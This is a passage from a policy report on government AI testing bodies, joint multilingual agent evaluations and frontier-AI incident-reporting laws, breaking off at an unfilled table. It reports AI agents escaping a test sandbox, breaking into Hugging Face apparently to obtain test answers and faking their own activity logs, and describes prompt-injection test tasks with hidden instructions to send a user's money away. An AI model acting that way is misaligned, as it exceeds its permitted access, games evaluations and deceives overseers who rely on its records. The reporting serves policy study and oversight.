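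1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. They also help to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that wishes to take part asks the government whether a model under development meets that threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
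4. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

The order does not mention the centre. The three lead agencies must consult several officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. The centre, which had five testing agreements and three years of experience, therefore had no guaranteed part in designing the government's main testing process.

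The process is also narrow because it measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattack would fall below the threshold. The order limits the government's access to thirty days and sets no minimum. The 2024 agreements were broader on paper, because they promised access to major new models whatever their strengths.

The order also does not require developers to take part, and it explicitly rules out using the section to create a licence or permit for releasing models. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets this as a retreat after a brief interest in licensing. The Congressional Research Service notes that under a voluntary scheme, developers might decline to join, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short. It also notes that the order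 provided no new money.

However, a company might not feel that participation is entirely voluntary. According to the same briefing, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether to refuse a review would know that the government had other ways to interfere with a release.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a policy proposal published on 9 October 2026, objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. Its author, Mingyan Liu, recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which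 also contains the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA. Liu also wants NIST, the US centre's parent agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would give NIST a more clearly defined role.

### The framework that stayed secret

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to implement section 3. On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day the White House briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

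Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that several of these companies had not seen the details before the meeting. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported two days later that the companies present had agreed to the arrangement. If both accounts are right, some companies had little time to negotiate. The framework may have involved little that was new, since Semafor also expected it to mirror evaluations already under way.

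Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports, citing three unnamed sources, that only participating companies would see the text. Smaller developers therefore could not look up whether their models were covered or what joining would involve, and foreign governments could not find out whether they might count as trusted partners. When the White House asked developers in September to keep new models from the British institute, outsiders could not check whether the request followed the framework's rules.

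Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under freedom of information law and then sued. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, covered the lawsuit on 3 September. A week later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished. The government then released 132 pages of records, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

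The centre's exact role in the framework is not publicly known. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described the centre as playing "a role" in testing frontier systems before deployment. It may run most of the tests, since it already had the agreements and the staff, or only the unclassified ones, with the NSA handling the rest.

### The September pact and the new name

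On 29 September 2026 the White House announced a voluntary safety pact with leading AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. According to ABC News, by 8 November his administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

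The pact and the June order are easy to confuse because both are voluntary and involve many of the same companies. The August framework implements section 3 of the order, while the pact concerns how companies police themselves.

| | Executive Order 14409 | August framework | September pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 June 2026 | Complete by 1 August 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
| Purpose | Cyber defence, and a plan for classified testing of frontier models | Detailed terms for that testing | Safety commitments by the companies |
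| What companies do | May offer models for review | Give access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Police themselves |
| The centre's part | Not named; NIST's director is consulted | Some role in testing, details unpublished | None announced; the administration has not explained how it will monitor the pact |

A testing body whose staff visit companies and examine their models would be a natural choice to check compliance with such a pact. If nobody checks, the government will know only what the companies choose to report about their own conduct.

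The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence". He prefers "super intelligence". By 12 October news reports were using the centre's new name, CAISSI. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one came with no published change to the centre's tasks.

### Ten million dollars

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and a House bill would authorise twice as much. The Associated Press estimates that the centre's current funding is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That roughly matches the institute's own figure for 2025, between $80 million and $90 million at recent exchange rates.

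The American budget comes to $2 million for each of the five developers with testing agreements, if the centre spends nothing on Chinese models, technical guidelines or administration. Even with excellent staff, that limits how many models it can examine closely at once. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want this for selfish reasons, such as quicker reviews, but here its interests may well match the public's.

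### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 Reuters, citing the news website The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

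Burns lost his job in April, six months earlier. If the Commerce official is right, the White House was already involved in running the centre both then and when the public reports stopped in June.

The Associated Press story of 8 November adds that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It relies on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. No public document confirms the new reporting line, and the centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

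Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings might now be changed or toned down to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

The independence that critics want to protect had already proved weak. The centre lost two directors and most of its public reports while it was fully inside the Commerce Department. Moving its leaders would still remove a layer of separation between the testers and officials with political reasons to prefer a particular result. Cairncross's office, which reportedly made the September request to withhold models from Britain, would then supervise the American testers while helping to decide which governments could test a model.

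The more hopeful reading has some support too. Executive Order 14409 showed how little influence the centre had from inside NIST, whereas Kratsios and Cairncross both have a formal say in the NSA's decisions about covered models. A team that reports to them is more likely to have its findings read before a release. This would help to avoid producing figures that nobody uses, the failure that worried Whittlestone and Clark most.

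But more people were also gaining influence over AI policy. In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported, and named the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar. The centre's officials might be close to two advisers but not to the one in charge.

The promise of more money is the least convincing part, because Congress sets the centre's budget and the known efforts to raise it came from House members and OpenAI. A position near the president could help in the next budget round, but by November no report had described an increase.

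The British institute's experience suggests that a government testing body can have influence and still keep some independence. It too is part of a ministry, and its directors wrote directly to the Prime Minister, yet it continued to publish results on named American models. The US centre could do the same from Commerce or the White House if the administration let it publish. Without public reports, Congress and the public could not compare the testers' findings with what the White House then did, so they would have to take the centre's influence on trust.

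## Institutes in other countries and their network

Britain lost access to a new model for weeks in 2026 despite having the largest government testing team in the world. Other countries have far fewer resources. Several founded AI institutes in 2024 or early 2025, usually by giving an existing research body a new task, and developers have offered few of these institutes access to models before release.

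The table compares six of these bodies. Its figures come from different years and cover different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Country | Legal form | Staff and money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Joint body of 12 ministries and agencies and 5 research organisations | About 30 people in March 2026; ¥380 million in one supplementary budget | Guides, standards and a free testing tool; plans its own tests of frontier models |
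| South Korea | Unit of ETRI, a state-funded research institute | About 30 staff planned at its launch in 2024 | Tests of AI agents, mostly with partners |
| Singapore | Role given to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the host centre, from 2022 | Runs joint tests for other countries; guidance |
| Canada | Federal programme that works through existing research bodies | C$50 million over five years | Research, language expertise and guidance |
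| India | Hub linking universities and other partners, under the government's IndiaAI Mission | Shares the mission's budget | Research projects and tools for Indian conditions |
| China | Association of existing universities and laboratories | Staff belong to the members | Represents Chinese AI safety work abroad; members do their own testing |

### Japan's thirty people

Japan relies on a small institute and many partners. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts the institute's staff at about 30, some of them part-time, compared with about 200 at the British institute and about 60 each at the US centre and the EU's AI Office. A table from Japan's Cabinet Office puts the British institute's initial funding at more than 50 times the Japanese supplementary budget, although the Japanese institute may also have received other money.

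The institute's secretariat is part of the IPA, a government technology agency that answers to both the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo. The institute calls itself a "virtual organization" and admits that this makes it slow, because decisions pass through several layers and its partners follow different rules on handling information.

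Japan's institute has mostly produced guidance on what to evaluate, how to attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, how to check data quality and how to respond to incidents. In September 2025 it released free software and datasets that companies can use to test their own systems. It is not a regulator, as JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* points out, so companies can ignore its advice.

In October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic. According to a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office, the main items are sharing evaluation methods, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing where the technology is heading, but they do not include early access to models.

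The Japanese government wants its AI Safety Institute to do more. Its draft AI plan of December 2025 called for "immediately" doubling the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The prime minister has since spoken of about 200 people, but in March 2026 the institute still had about 30. It now plans to evaluate how people could misuse frontier models and to collect information on AI incidents. Slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) show that by July it had three teams, down from six in March, including one for evaluation and research.

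Claude Mythos made the matter more urgent. In June the government published a draft revision of its six-month-old plan, promising to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). By November, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*, it was going to ask American AI companies for early warning of software flaws. This is a more modest request than access to a model, and possibly easier to grant. Japan could repair its systems without handling the hacking tool that found the flaws.

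### The network and its new name

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network, which has no authority over developers, was set up to develop shared methods for testing AI so that one country's results are useful in another.

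At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a response to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex emphasised the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

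Britain and the United States had already dropped the word "safety" from the names of their own institutes. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that the US centre took part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would also use the network to advocate for US interests. A government with these aims can more easily support a body devoted to measurement than one devoted to safety. The United States had not taken part in the network's joint test in July 2025, but it hosted the San Diego meeting.

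The new name was also fairly accurate. The network had never ruled on whether a model was safe, and the reports on its 2025 tests said they were mainly about methods.

### Testing agents in nine languages

The network has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a test of chatbots in ten languages in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out a task in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of the agent test. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking.

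For Singapore's part, the institutes adapted tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. They translated the material from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Each language had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools, which imitated real software without affecting anything outside the test. The tasks set three kinds of trap:

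- The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or website that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails.
- The request is innocent but easy to handle badly. One task asks the agent to post a set of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks what to do.

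Singapore ran two anonymised models through the tasks, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller one that anyone could download (Model B). Two other AI models judged the results. Each country's staff then marked the runs in the languages they knew, and their marks decided the official score.

Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B passed 23% on average, with a range of 14% to 35%. Results were slightly better in English overall, but not for every model or type of risk.

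Differences between languages may be partly due to chance, because Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once. Model A, for example, passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of about 15 tasks. With 156 tasks and a score near 50%, chance alone gives each score a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

Some high scores also came from incompetence. On leaks of sensitive information, Model B did eight points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute, which analysed the Farsi results, found that the models' tools failed much more often in Farsi. It also suspected that the models were worse at following an attacker's hidden instructions in Farsi, which would make them harder to hijack. It therefore expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

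The AI judges were unreliable too. One disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient. For example, they classed as harmless a user's request that the agent move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the humans. If countries relied on AI judges alone, a model could look safer in one country's tests than in another's only because the judges were more lenient in that country's language.

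### Why the same test can give different answers

The hacking part of the exercise examined how much a score depends on the settings. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two downloadable models, E and F, 119 hacking challenges from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time.

Removing a tool or rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score on the easier benchmark by about 39% but barely changed Model F's. Two governments could therefore publish quite different results for the same copy of Model E, even if both followed sensible procedures.

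Faults in the tests also lowered scores. Signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file or a service that timed out, appeared in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one challenge gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which ruined four of the ten attempts. Someone had to read the transcripts to find this out, because scores don't show why an attempt failed.

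The earlier chatbot test had shown that translation can change what a question measures. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on five kinds of harm, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. On average, Mistral Large gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and Gemma 2 did so 73.7% of the time. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. But one prompt, meant to test whether a model would help with copyright infringement, concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute was judging the answers by Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired in 2016, so a model that helped the user would not have been assisting infringement.

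Vij and colleagues concluded that testers should rewrite prompts for each culture instead of translating them literally. This makes each test more realistic but makes scores harder to compare, because the prompts differ between countries. A reasonable compromise would be a shared core of tasks with identical settings, plus a local set that each country reports separately.

The network has since put some of these lessons into guidance. In February 2026 it published points of agreement on automated tests. Its first full best-practice document followed at a meeting in Seoul later that year, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The best-practice document covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, getting a model's best performance, and logging and debugging test runs. The French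 institute added that testers with few resources should first identify the decision a test should inform, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds a signal.

### Can small states pool the work?

Joint testing saves effort. No small institute could have covered nine languages alone, and the exercises revealed problems that an English-speaking team would probably have missed. But pooling the work did not give every member the same ability to test.

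*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each institute did in the three exercises. The countries that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the AI Office ran some tests of their own. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any exercise. Kenya's part grew from marking answers in Kiswahili to designing fraud tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments.

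Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain this division of labour. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that either country may have chosen its role, and that reports may omit some of what participants did. Specialising is also a sensible way to use 30 people. But it could leave Kenya unable to repeat the test on a new model later, because it would have the questions but not the computing power, access or practice to run them.

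Adan and colleagues want every participant to lead at least one group of tasks, receive model access and computing power directly, and keep the right to publish and to reuse the tools. These changes would spread skills more evenly but make each exercise slower and more expensive. The network already struggles to hold joint exercises regularly, and Adan and colleagues found none after July 2025.

South Korea and Singapore continued testing together. In January 2026 they reported on a test of whether agents could complete everyday office and customer service tasks without leaking data, a weakness found in the larger exercise. They published a fuller account in June (Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute, 2026). Two institutes can agree on tasks and translations more easily than nine, so small groups may be a more practical way to share work.

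None of this yet amounts to monitoring, because the models, tasks and languages changed between exercises. Seah and colleagues warn against direct comparison with the previous round. Small states would learn more about the direction of AI from a modest fixed test, run every quarter on each important new model, than from another large exercise with a new design.

Access to models is a harder problem because the institutes cannot solve it by pooling staff. All but one of the models selected for the two testing exercises in 2025 were publicly downloadable. In June 2026, US export restrictions on Anthropic's models shut out nine of the network's ten members at once.

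For now, small states can monitor downloadable models well if they share the work. Their view of the frontier is then about eight months behind, if DeepSeek V4 Pro is representative. That is early enough to plan for changes in jobs or for fraud in local languages, but too late to patch a power grid before a new hacking model appears. For that, they need warnings from the developer or from a government that has tested the model. Britain could share its institute's findings, but only as far as its confidentiality agreements with developers allow.

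## Legal duties to report compared with voluntary disclosure

Governments can ask developers for early warning or require it by law. Britain, the US centre and Japan asked for it, while legal duties have been rarer. The United States had a federal duty for less than 15 months, California has had one since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. China has run a compulsory system since 2022, mostly for purposes other than early warning, and the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers.

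### What a law adds to goodwill

Under a voluntary system, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that discloses no incidents has had none or has chosen not to disclose them. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that their models had broken out of a test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The public could not tell whether anything similar had happened at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Meta disclosed an incident later that summer. Where the law requires a report, a company that files none is either indicating to officials that nothing reportable happened or breaking the law.

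A legal duty to report also helps companies that would like to be open. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* points out that a developer may hesitate to publish bad news unless its competitors have to do the same. The law can also set a deadline, instead of leaving the timing to the company, and punish false answers.

Promises are also easier to drop than laws. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED. A statute still binds a company when its management changes, and it stays in force after an election unless legislators repeal it. An executive order gives much less protection against such changes.

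### What it costs

Reports on frontier models contain trade secrets and can contain information that attackers could use. An agency that collects every developer's account of its own weaknesses becomes a good target for a foreign intelligence service. To limit the damage from a leak, *Responsible Reporting* suggests that only governments see how a company trained a model, while other developers and outside experts see the risks and safeguards. A company might also report a dangerous capability to only some government agencies.

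Legal liability is harder to deal with. A company that must report every bad test result may test less, as Mulani and Whittlestone also warned, and the results it reports may help someone sue it. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability for what it reports. But if the protection is too broad, a company could avoid liability for serious negligence by reporting it.

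A reporting duty also creates paperwork but little insight for either side if the office receiving the reports cannot understand them or act on them. *Responsible Reporting* says that the office needs secure systems, technical skill, the authority to respond and enough independence to do so impartially.

Companies can also challenge a duty to report in court. In September 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, finding that a California law probably violated the company's freedom of speech by making social media platforms report to the state on how they moderated hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report an event, such as the theft of a model, is probably less vulnerable to this kind of challenge than a duty to explain the company's views on catastrophic risk, because a theft is less a matter of opinion.

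### The federal duty of 2023

In July 2023, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues told the White House science office in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* that developers should have to report training runs above a certain size. They suggested starting with a voluntary pilot. They also wanted sellers of very large amounts of computing power to check their customers' identities, as banks do.

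President Biden went straight to compulsion. Executive Order 14110, signed that October, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order set three provisional thresholds:

- models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations
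- computing clusters in a single data centre, with fast internal networks, that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training

The first and third thresholds are related. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster exactly at the line would complete a reportable training run in less than 12 days:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs might achieve 40% of the maximum, so a run would more realistically take about a month. A cluster a tenth of that size would need almost ten months, and its owner would have to report the run but not the cluster.

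Developers had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they secured those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

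The model threshold was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so the duty mainly applied to models that companies were still planning. The duty was also vague. *Responsible Reporting* notes that the order required "information, reports, or records" without specifying their contents.

The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had started using the Act to make developers report. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, then carried out a pilot survey, and in September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule:

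1. Each quarter, a company would notify BIS of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that it had started or planned to start within six months.
2. BIS would send questions about training, security, ownership of the weights and test results. The company would have 30 days to answer.
3. BIS could ask for clarification, with seven days to reply.
4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter for the next seven quarters.

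The last step would have required a company to state in writing that it had nothing to report, so BIS would not have had to interpret silence. The burden would have been small, since BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

Trump ended the reporting duty when he revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. The Commerce Department has not published what companies reported while the duty was in force.

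### Was it a proper use of the Act?

The Commerce Department relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information needed to administer the Act. BIS had long used this section to send compulsory surveys to industries important to defence. Anyone who wilfully refused to answer risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

Supporters argued that AI models were becoming part of the defence industrial base, so the government needed to know who could build them, whether they were reliable and whether a foreign state could steal them. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Answering questions is also a much lighter burden than making goods on government orders, which the Act can require.

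Opponents, including Republicans in Congress and the technology trade group NetChoice, replied that the Act exists to secure supplies in an emergency and that it does not allow the government to supervise the safety of commercial software indefinitely. The Supreme Court had also grown more sceptical of agencies that claim large new powers under old laws.

The case for using the Act was strongest for the reports on computing clusters and the security of model weights, which resemble the information BIS asks other industries for. It was weaker for red-team results, at least where the tests did not concern weapons or cyberattacks. No court ruled on the question before the order ended. A court victory would not have secured the duty, because the next president could still revoke the order on his first day.

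### California's SB 53

California created a legal duty to report in *Senate Bill No. 53*, which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings, the Washington think tank, describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments by companies into public accountability.

The law covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Reinforcement learning and later changes to the model count towards the total, but for a distilled model, the stronger model's training does not appear to. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, are "large" and have more duties:

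- They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one incident of certain kinds.
- When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part.
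- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The default is every three months, but a developer can set another "reasonable schedule".

The internal-use summaries could be the most useful for early warning, but they are confidential, and the law gives the office no way to demand the test results behind them. The clause letting the state pass reports to the federal government mentions incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but not these summaries.

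All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone faces imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

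Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised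 the late amendments that narrowed the coverage. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Critics had predicted that California would struggle to check the disclosures SB 53 requires. Before the bill passed, Assembly staff observed that it set no particular standards for them. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

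### An escape below the threshold

The first serious test came that summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. They found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to OpenAI's test. About 700 AI agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

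On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law defines four kinds of critical incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. That leaves the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring.

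The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED says this covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but it may not, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. So there was at least an argument for reporting the incident. However, the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

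The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. But it limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident the company had not disclosed, in which its agents hijacked a German website in May.

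In this case, voluntary disclosure produced far more information than the law did, but OpenAI decided what the investigators could see. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation, which does not depend on the company's invitation.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits, and auditors might have noticed the weak containment. Wiener was also running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but later asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

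### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

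| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Public access to incident reports | None; yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | Exempt from the public records law |
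| Whistleblowers | Special protection for some safety staff | The state's general labour law |
| Filings by early December 2026 | Frameworks and model reports published; any confidential filings remain secret | Registration open since 10 November; no incident reports due yet |

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the penalties, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out the definitions.

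The faster deadline would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because New York defines catastrophic risk much as California does. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the attack probably fell below the thresholds of all three state laws, and that even for a reportable incident the laws would require little more than a summary.

New York has also had little time to build an office that can use the reports. DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 17 November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

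Small state offices could help one another by sharing the reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Each state would then not have to interpret the same incident alone, but more people would have access to sensitive reports.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", which sets the state's current rules. On the default schedule, the Office of Emergency Services should have received three rounds of internal-use summaries by then or soon after. The public may never learn whether it did, because the yearly report due from 2027 covers only incidents.

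### China's compulsory filing

China requires companies to file information before or soon after they offer certain AI services to the public. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had ten working days after launch to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They must describe the algorithm's type and use, and submit a self-assessment. Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended this system to generative AI and added a security assessment, and in practice a chatbot needs approval before a public launch.

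A 2024 technical standard shows what the regulator wants to know. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable in a manual check of at least 1,000 of them. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones.

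This system covers unwilling companies and gives the regulator power over them, because an unregistered chatbot cannot legally serve the public. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and publishes their names. But the rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. The standard mentions self-copying models and AI-written malware as long-term concerns, but sets no test for them. The regulator may therefore know a good deal about how a chatbot answers political questions but very little about whether an internal model can hack a power company.

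### Following one test result

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold in the company's safety rules, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). Incident-reporting laws did not require the announcement, since a high test score is not an incident.

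The table shows how each system would handle a similar result. In this invented example, a large American developer completes the test on 1 March, when it is already using the model internally, and releases the model on 1 August.

| System | When officials learn of the result | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
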